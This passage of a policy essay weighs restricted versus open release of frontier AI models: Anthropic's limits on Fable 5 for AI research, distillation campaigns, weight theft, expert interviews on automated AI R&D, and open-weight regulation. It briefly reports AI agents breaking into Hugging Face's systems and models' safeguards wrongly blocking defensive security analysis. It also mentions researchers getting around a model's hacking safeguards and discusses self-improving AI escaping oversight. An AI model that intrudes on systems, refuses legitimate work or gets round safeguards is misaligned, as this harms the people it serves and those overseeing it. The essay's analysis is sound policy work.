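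A follower who triggers the limit gets a weaker assistant, but still a good one. By Anthropic's own figures, Fable 5 scored 80 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, compared with 69.2 for Opus 4.8 and 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, another programming test, they scored 29.3, 13.4 and 5.7 respectively. These tests don't measure frontier AI research, but they suggest that the limit sets a follower back by about one model. This resembles the race example in which the leader shared only a four-month-old model, which is a strong defence if the leader is improving quickly.

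The limit also has the enforcement problem that Whitfill raised, because a small experiment that a follower will later repeat at a larger scale looks like any other machine-learning project. Anthropic says it doesn't want to restrict most such projects anyway.

### Safety reasons and competitive reasons

The record supports both explanations for the limit. The revised system card still refers to the original version as "competitive use safeguards", and the ban on building competing models applies no matter how careful the competitor is. Anthropic has a programme that gives vetted biologists fuller access to its models, and has announced one for computer-security specialists. It describes no similar programme for AI developers with good safeguards, though one would be natural if safety were the only concern.

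But a company that cared only about competition would probably have chosen a broader limit. Many competing products need only a fine-tuned small model, and Anthropic restricted almost none of that work. In its February risk report, four months before the release, it had also named the danger of speeding up other developers.

The safety reason was weaker in June than it later became. In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its progress. If the model sped up Anthropic's work only modestly, it would probably have done the same for most rivals. METR later found a roughly twofold speedup, which strengthens the safety reason, though that finding includes newer models.

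### Howard's proposal

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, suggested the reverse of Anthropic's policy. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, but everyone else could use it that way. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote in a thread that Willison reproduces. Howard thought this arrangement would also prevent a dangerous imbalance of power. He doesn't want a slowdown, and offered the idea as a test for companies that say they want one.

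His claim holds for a while if the leader stops all frontier research. Followers can then improve a great deal without advancing the frontier, because they are only catching up to the leader. But once a follower passes the leader, the frontier has moved. Howard's rule would then apply to the new leader, and the old one could start using the new leader's model.

The proposal also restricts less than the claim requires, because the leader is still allowed to do frontier research with its second-best model. The table uses the speeds from the earlier race example. The leader gains 30 ECI points a year with its best model and 15 without it. The follower starts 5 points behind and gains 20 points a year with the leader's model and 15 without it. The last two rows assume everyone else gets each new leader's model immediately.

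| What the leader may do | How far the frontier moves in a year |
|---|---|
| Use its best model | 30 points |
| Use only its older models | 15 points |
| No frontier research while it leads | 9 points |

In the last case, the frontier stands still for three months, until the follower has gained 5 points. The two developers then keep overtaking each other, and the frontier moves at about 12 points a year. In the middle case, the follower catches up after a year, and the frontier then moves at about 19 points a year. Real models arrive months apart, so the lead would change less smoothly, but the frontier doesn't stop for long in either case. The rule is least effective in a close race, because the standstill would last less than three weeks if the follower were only 1 point behind.

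Howard's proposal limits the leader's advantage more. If both developers use the leader's best model at these speeds, the follower is 15 points behind after a year, whereas under his rule it has caught up by then.

The rule would be hard to enforce. Someone would have to rank the models, including those that companies haven't released, and different tests can put different models first. A company near the top could avoid the rule by delaying its tests or by stopping just short of first place. Inspectors would also need to see how the leading company's staff used the model. Anthropic's classifiers could in principle check its own employees' requests, but the leading company would have to let outsiders confirm that nobody had switched them off.

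The rule would also need to cover what the best model had already produced. Otherwise, the leader could keep using training code the model had written, or better algorithms it had found, before the company took first place. "Everyone else" would need access at a price they could afford and without limits like those on Fable 5. Other companies would have to accept the same terms before they took the lead, or the first leader to comply would lose its place to a rival that didn't.

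### Staged releases and a closed account

Companies also withhold their best models for a time. Anthropic first gave its Mythos-class models to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. Lambert estimates that at least two months passed between the end of training and the public release of Fable 5, though he based this on the original Mythos launch and calls it an imperfect measure. At the leader's faster pace in the race example, two months of progress adds 5 ECI points.

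The public then lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. The US government restricted its export on 12 June after Amazon researchers got around its safeguards against hacking. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases. Alberto's *Fable is Back* quotes the company's finding that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Anyone could already download Kimi, so the restriction did little to keep this ability from spreading.

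OpenAI then released its GPT-5.6 models in stages, which Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* attributes to alarm over Anthropic's experience. In September, Anthropic again offered two versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to its *System Card* (2026), they have identical weights, but vetted life scientists can use Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions on biology.

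The stated reasons for these stages mostly concern hacking and biological weapons, and the choice of who gets early access fits those reasons. Anthropic also says that broad filters allowed an earlier release. In its account of later work on the biology filter, it estimates that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Even so, each stage gives the company's researchers extra time with a model their rivals can't use.

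OpenAI's plan to end Cursor's access to its models looks more commercial. Cursor makes a program for writing code with AI, and offered its users models from several companies. After SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, bought Cursor, OpenAI announced the plan on 28 August 2026 and proposed 12 November as the cutoff date.

The purchase had made a customer part of a competitor. A coding program handles both the programmer's request and the model's answer, and can record which suggestions the programmer keeps. Its owner could therefore collect excellent training data without creating false accounts. Whether or not SpaceX intended to do this, OpenAI would have had to trust a rival not to. SpaceX also has plenty of chips, so it is the kind of follower that could gain most from a better model.

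### What Anthropic says rivals copied

Some followers take a model's outputs without permission. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but resellers get around this with large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests used for copying with those of ordinary customers.

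The three campaigns had different aims. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. Moonshot focused on coding, tool use and longer tasks, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning. MiniMax, by far the largest user of the three, wanted coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

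Anthropic says it identified those responsible by tracing accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, matching details of requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and comparing the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's product plans. But it didn't publish the underlying records, and Lambert considers the claims too opaque to believe fully. Neither Anthropic's post nor The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) includes a reply from any of the three companies.

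OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026), and had complained to a committee of the US Congress earlier in February 2026. In September, Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. According to 93.5 The Lloyd, the seven included Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and operators linked to Alibaba ran the largest campaign. The reporting period began in December 2025, so Moonshot and DeepSeek may be included because of campaigns Anthropic had already disclosed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one case of distillation involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, so the classifiers did not deter every attempt.

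The number of exchanges roughly indicates how much text each company could have collected. The table assumes 5,000 tokens of output per exchange and a price of $25 per million tokens, half what Anthropic charged for Fable 5's output. The figure for Alibaba is less certain than the others because it comes from ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a short summary of another outlet's article.

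| Alleged user | Exchanges | Output tokens | Price of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.75 billion | $19,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 17 billion | $425,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 65 billion | $1.6 million |
| Operators linked to Alibaba | 151 million | 755 billion | $19 million |

Epoch AI estimated that distilling a reasoning model would take about 4 billion tokens. On these assumptions, DeepSeek collected less than a fifth of that amount, and the others collected at least several times that amount. Even the largest campaign would have cost less than many training runs. But the length of an exchange is a guess, and the amount of text is only part of what matters. For example, thousands of grades can guide a model through reinforcement learning on its own answers, even though each grade may be a single number.

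These figures don't show how much better the followers' models became. Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but gives no measurement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's later figures and a September advisory from American agencies don't show the improvement either. A proper test would train two copies of the same model, one with Claude's answers and one with the best data available without them. The companies that collected the answers are in the best position to run it, but have little reason to publish the result.

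The three companies likely benefited somewhat, judging by the results with models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The skills they targeted are also useful for AI research, although the ability to choose a good research question is probably harder to copy through distillation.

Lambert suspects that sellers can't fully stop this kind of copying without making their models worse. He argues that reasoning models tend to reveal their reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models. He also has little sympathy for companies that complain when a rival pays for answers and uses them, even if the terms forbid it.

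### Theft of weights

Someone who steals the weights avoids all of these limits, because Fable 5's classifiers are separate from the model.

In 2024, researchers at RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The first should stop amateurs, the second professional hackers looking for easy targets, and the third criminal groups and insiders. The fourth should withstand ordinary operations by the most capable states, and the fifth their highest-priority operations. The researchers thought protection against the strongest attackers would take years of further investment.

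Anthropic doesn't claim to have reached the top of this scale. In its June system card, it wrote that a highly capable state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting the unrestricted biological abilities of Mythos 5, for example by stealing the weights. The same theft would give the state whatever ability the model has to do AI research. Anthropic did not think such states were prioritizing these attempts, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market.

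A model's size gives its owner some protection against theft, because a larger model takes longer to copy. Anthropic described early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights when it introduced its current security standard in 2025. Copying a model the size of Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, takes about 31 hours at 100 megabits per second but about 130 days at 1 megabit per second, which gives the owner much more time to notice the theft.

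Weights are harder to protect when they are in many places. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so copies probably run in several companies' data centres. If it also runs Claude on the chips it rents from SpaceX, some copies are on a competitor's machines. Encryption and strict access rules can reduce the risk, but Anthropic still has to trust more people and equipment than it would if it owned all the machines.

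There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights from the company that trained it. The best-known confirmed cases are leaks by people who had been given a copy. In 2023, Meta shared its first LLaMA models with approved researchers, and somebody soon posted the weights online. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared on a public website, and its chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Neither model was the most capable of its time, but both cases show that a developer can't take weights back once they are public.

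The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A thief has good reason to keep quiet, and a company may not notice the theft or may not want to announce it. A follower could also run a stolen model only inside its own laboratory, so outsiders would see only somewhat faster progress.

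## Expert testimony and policy analysis: is wide release safer?

Outsiders also have trouble seeing how a leading developer uses a model reserved for its own staff. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 AI researchers whether they expected companies to keep their best models internal once AI could do AI research, and what dangers they saw in such AI.

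### What 25 researchers expected

Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, and 25 agreed. The researchers had found seven of the 25 by searching the research literature, eight through conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and all took place in August and September 2025.

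Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, found in 18 transcripts, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. The fear that laws and human understanding would fall behind appears in 17. The paper's abstract lists concentrated power among the most frequent concerns, but it appears in only six transcripts. Two interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Many more had doubts about explosive growth, most often citing a shortage of compute.

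Twenty people gave a clear answer about what companies would do with a model that could speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep it internal, four expected them to sell it, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. The abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for their own use. The two counts may differ because someone can expect a company to sell a weaker version and keep the strongest for itself.

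The most common reason for keeping a model internal was that selling it would help competitors. The second most common was that chips serving customers can't run the company's own AI researchers. One former frontier-company researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in salaries. The need for revenue and investment, which favors release, came up in ten transcripts. A start-up founder pointed out that holding a model back is expensive because the laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year.

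Events since then have matched the mixed answers best. OpenAI sells a model that it rates High for AI self-improvement. Anthropic sells Fable 5 but limits the model's help with frontier AI research, and METR's November study covered models that Anthropic had not released.

Interviews like these are good evidence of why people hold their views but poor evidence of how common those views are, because the sample wasn't random and most of those invited didn't take part. Even among the 182, the share who would have agreed with the 20 could be anything from 11 to 97 percent. The smaller counts are especially uncertain because one author devised the categories for the answers and Claude helped assign people to them for the charts.

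The interviews also can't settle whether the danger is real. Staff at frontier companies took it more seriously than academics did, and said this was because they had watched sceptical predictions fail. Some added that firm believers often leave academia to join these companies. More sceptical interviewees pointed out that the companies answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their models can do. All three explanations are plausible.

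### If only one group has the model

Some of the interviewees worried that a single company or state could gain power that nobody could check. The argument has four premises:

1. A developer whose AI can do AI research will improve its models faster than its rivals can.
2. It will keep that AI, and the better models that follow, mostly to itself.
3. A large enough lead in AI gives its holder great economic, military or political power.
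4. Nobody outside will be able to see what the holder is doing or stop it.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, supports the first premise. The second premise is only partly true, because leaders need customers to pay for their chips. The third premise is the least tested. It requires a lead in AI to turn into other kinds of power before rivals catch up, and earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity spread too slowly for that.

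Releasing the model widely would make the second premise false but would have less effect on the first. In the earlier worked example, a leader with ten times the compute still had five times the follower's research effort after sharing its model with the follower. So wide release is a weak remedy for a lead that comes mainly from chips.

Wide release is a better remedy for the ordinary power a supplier has over its customers. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, people who hold their own model are like free yeomen, and people who depend on a company's permission are like serfs. Nobody can raise the price of a downloaded model, read the user's requests or close the account. That independence is worth having even if the leader is building something much better.

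The fourth premise depends mostly on law. Hyperdimensional supports requiring the largest companies to include outside evaluators in their development teams, disclose worrying incidents and undergo audits. The author wants laws that keep humans in control of AI development but opposes a ban on using AI as a research tool. People have long used a technology to produce more of it, as when smiths used iron to make more iron.

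Inspection of this kind doesn't require anyone to share a model. But the inspectors need the right to publish what they find, and Anthropic was able to remove most of METR's best evidence from its report. A state that builds such a model would be harder to check than a company, because it would also control the inspectors.

### If many developers have the model

The argument against wide release also has four premises:

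1. If the model is widely available, more developers can try to build self-improving AI.
2. Some of them will have weak safeguards, or will remove the ones that came with the model.
3. Nobody can recall weights after their release.
4. A serious enough failure by one developer could harm everyone.

The danger then grows with the number of developers. Suppose each has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 6 percent with three developers, 18 percent with ten, and 45 percent with 30.

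In this calculation, a start-up with 50 chips is as dangerous as Anthropic, which is surely wrong. If most of the danger comes from large experiments near the frontier, dividing the same chips among more developers adds little to it. Carelessness matters more, since one developer with a 10 percent chance of disaster adds about as much risk as five with 2 percent each.

There is good evidence that many developers do little testing before they release a model. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four testing practices for open-weight models and checked whether the developers of 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 had followed them. One family met all four, and most met none. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of versions of open-weight models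 with safeguards deliberately removed are available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. These findings mostly concern misuse, such as hacking. A developer that skips those tests would probably also be careless about an AI that helps design its successor, though nobody seems to have measured this.

Astral Codex Ten gives a reason to worry less. The best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones for several years. If the leading companies learned to make their AI safe, they would have a more capable AI to defend against a dangerous open one. The essay adds that nobody has yet learned to do that, so hobbyists would not be disrupting a situation that the big companies have under control.

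The six-month lead disappears if the leaders slow down. Suppose they pause for a year while a follower six months behind keeps gaining 15 ECI points a year. The follower catches up after six months and is 7.5 points ahead by the end of the pause. If the leaders had released their best weights just before the pause, the follower would have been level with them from the start. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* makes a similar objection to published scenarios, arguing that open models may be much riskier when the frontier slows. The essay also raises the question of what states with their own hackers and chips could do with an open model only a year behind.

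A pause in development has to cover everyone, in every country, who has enough compute to continue. Wide release makes this harder because it lets all of them get the model.

### Whether chips keep the number of contenders small

If compute is scarce enough, a pause would still have to cover only a few developers. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that today's open-weight models can't work well enough, or for long enough, to start recursive self-improvement, and that developers behind the frontier couldn't use them for it anyway because training and experiments take so much compute. danielms works at a company that serves open-weight models, but the essay calls for a halt to frontier development, so it isn't a general defense of the industry.

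The record of compute use supports this for now. A few dozen agents fit on 16 chips, but Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in one quarter. However, the compute needed for a given project falls each year. The table shows how many chips would be needed to repeat a project that takes 100,000 today, using the lowest and middle estimates of that fall.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
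|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 |
| 6 times | 17,000 | 2,800 | 460 |

Researchers estimated these rates from final training runs, so the cost of the experiments before those runs may fall more slowly. But if the middle rate is roughly right, many universities and start-ups will be able to attempt in three years a project that only a handful of companies can attempt now.

The leaders benefit from the same savings, so danielms's argument still works for the frontier. A group that needs three years to afford today's project won't overtake them. The argument works less well for a fixed level of ability that is dangerous in anyone's hands. Suppose a model at some level can start a self-sustaining acceleration. The leaders would reach that level first, and smaller groups would reach it a few years later unless somebody stopped them. Scarce compute gives governments those years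 to prepare.

### Gains for people outside the leading companies

One of the clearest cases for open weights comes from July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards misclassified the work as hacking and blocked it. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own servers. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier but good enough for the task.

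Safety researchers and universities gain in a similar way. They can download a model, examine its internal activity, modify the model, and publish tests that others can repeat on the same version. Paying customers usually can't examine a model's internal activity or modify the model, and the seller may retire it before anyone can repeat their tests. Most of this research doesn't need the newest model, so late releases would hurt these researchers less than they would hurt a rival company.

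Governments without a leading AI company already build on open weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty are language models, and builders have disclosed how they made 40 of them. Of those 40, 19 started from an open-weight model, 17 started from scratch, and four did both.

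These governments can keep the model they have, but they depend on someone else for the next one. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* says that if China stopped releasing its best models, products built on them would keep working but fall behind. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that if Europe used Chinese models uncritically, it would replace its dependence on American companies with another one.

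*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a congressional report from November on American companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, told congressional staff that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Paid access to American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as access to Chinese ones. Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so it did not have to train one from scratch.

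The company that releases the weights can also gain. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, explains in GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) that outside developers improve the model and build software around it, which especially helps a company trying to catch up with the leader. The leader gains less because it gives up more by releasing its best model.

### The July letter and its opponents

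On 24 July 2026, shortly after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a group of companies published an open letter against restrictions on open weights. The number of signatories grew from about 35 to more than 200, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. In the version on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they argue that open models lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They also argue that defenders need models as good as the advanced AI attackers already use, and that relying on a few closed models means one failure would do great damage.

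The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid premature restrictions. They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

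Their security argument is strong for hacking, where a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find a weakness first. The Hugging Face case is a good example. It is less clear how the argument applies to AI research, because a second developer that races to improve its own AI doesn't protect anyone from the first. The letter doesn't discuss AI systems that build their successors, and it mentions "self-improving models" only as something customers could own.

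Anthropic didn't sign. It has said that it never supported a ban and that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should face mandatory safety tests. It also wants stronger action against chip smuggling and large-scale distillation. In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, Iaso (2026) quotes this position and calls it a ban in practice.

Whether a testing requirement amounts to a ban on open models depends on the test. Most open models would pass a test of how they behave as released, but a test that required safeguards to survive retraining might stop every capable one, because nobody yet knows how to build such safeguards reliably. A supporter of testing could reply that tests are meant to stop unsafe models, and that a model nobody can make safe shouldn't be public. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi makes a similar argument that no law can both let anyone publish any model and prevent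 a catastrophe caused by one.

Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter, thinks opponents overrate their own controls. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) points out that a company can cut off its customers, but the people it fears most were probably never customers. Most developers of the strongest open models are also outside Washington's reach. This is a good argument against trying to undo past releases or expecting American law to stop Chinese ones. It has little bearing on whether a leading American company should publish its next model, which nobody outside the company can copy yet without stealing it.

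Both camps have money at stake. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that Nvidia would rather sell chips to many small builders than to a few large ones, and that OpenAI signed a defence of distillation after accusing DeepSeek of the practice. The newspaper adds that Anthropic's preferred rules favour whoever already owns the compute. Most AI safety organisations have taken neither side, according to Astral Codex Ten. Its author is also neutral and expects the problem to become clearer without a ban.

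### American, European and Chinese rules

The White House wrote in its 2025 AI Action Plan that open models have "geostrategic value", but American officials disagree about Chinese open models. In July 2026 the administration was reportedly considering putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. GZERO Media says this would effectively bar Americans from accessing the laboratories' models without a licence. The November congressional report recommends building up American alternatives, along with chip controls and action against distillation.

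The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July, would require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents and the risks of models they use internally. The reports on internal use would help address the danger of concentrated power. According to thezvi, the bill would also create an emergency power to shut models down, reserve full licensing for companies with very large revenue and AI spending, and permanently override state laws. Another bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development.

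The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers who publish a model under a free and open licence are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 is above the compute threshold and that DeepSeek-V3, which scores higher, is below it. As training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models will fall below the threshold unless regulators change it. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but copies people have already downloaded would remain.

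China has been the main supplier of capable open weights, and its government may start to limit them. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging three-tier system. Developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Openness has helped China make up for a shortage of compute, which leading Chinese founders say leaves the country about two years behind. It also gives Chinese chip makers a model to design for.

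In October, Beijing announced draft export controls on AI. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing policy and considers what the controls would mean for countries that want AI of their own. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but isn't doing so now. This fits Webster's (2026) view in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government insists on both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

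If the Chinese proposals kept China's best models in the country, followers elsewhere would have to wait for weaker releases or pay American companies, whatever the US government decided about open weights.

### What each control can reach

A government has the most control before a release, while the weights are on machines that the developer owns or rents. It can require tests, security against theft, or a licence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding how open each release should be by rigorously assessing its risks. This would leave room for many releases, since the choice would no longer be only between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A government's rules bind only developers under its authority, so a strict American rule wouldn't bind Moonshot.

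Even on a closed model, export controls can cut off people they weren't aimed at. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes the American order of 12 June, which required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. It couldn't have done this with open-weight models, because users could run their own copies.

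Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a release, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips and large cloud accounts are the most promising, because a developer needs many chips to build a successor and can't copy them like a file. A government could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent thousands of chips and to stop large training runs during a pause, but it could hardly notice someone running 50 agents on two servers. It would also have to lower its threshold as training got cheaper, by the factors in the table above, until the rules covered ordinary businesses.

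Open weights also weaken chip controls somewhat. *Geopolitical Considerations*, an analysis by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, warned that rivals could learn about design and training from open models, which could undercut the aim of the controls. But a country that receives the weights still needs chips to build its own next model. The controls therefore do more to slow a country in building better AI than to stop it from using AI, and the limit on building matters more for self-improvement.

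Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models. An American ban could probably stop Hugging Face and the big cloud companies from offering them, and most large firms would comply, but it couldn't reach foreign websites or copies on private machines. It would barely affect a determined follower abroad, while American start-ups and universities would lose a cheap base for their work.

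Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had similar doubts about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One said it would be "a nightmare" to verify that everyone was obeying them. Others thought a precise limit, such as a benchmark score, would soon stop matching the real danger. Several preferred requiring companies to report how much of their AI research they had automated.

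### Older models and public compute

A government could also encourage releases that help outsiders without giving away the leader's newest model. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving leading laboratories the protection from antitrust law that they want so they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In exchange, they would agree to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once independent evaluators had judged each one safe enough.

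The institute admits that the acceptable range is narrow, because a release has to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe to publish and no threat to the company's secrets. The best open-weight models have been measured at roughly four to seven months behind the frontier, so an American model released after a year's delay would be worse than models anyone can already download. A model released after three months would be useful to followers, but evaluators would have had little time to learn what it can do. If China stopped its releases, older American models would become much more valuable.

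Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, would rather have the government fund new open models by promising tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose models meet set standards for performance and safety. Leading companies could also sell the right to distil their models. Buyers would get good training data without using fraudulent accounts, and sellers would know who was copying which models. Hedlin thinks American open models would also make a safety agreement with China easier, because both countries would be accepting limits on models they already have.

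The July letter's request for public compute addresses what followers lack most, but the sums would have to be large. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $100 million a year pays for about 4,600 chips running all the time. Divided among 100 research groups, that is 46 chips each, enough to run nearly three copies of Kimi K3 with no chips left for experiments. Anthropic spent $100 million on compute every two days in the second quarter of 2026. A public programme would do more for research if it gave most of the chips to a few groups with good ideas and let them publish the results.

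Public compute has an advantage over open weights for anyone worried about many developers racing each other, because the owner can withdraw access. A public compute programme could require safety plans, keep records of large experiments and end a project that became dangerous. It could also reserve time for safety research, which has fewer commercial funders. These conditions would also give the government that owned the chips a say in who does AI research, so someone independent would need to check its choices.
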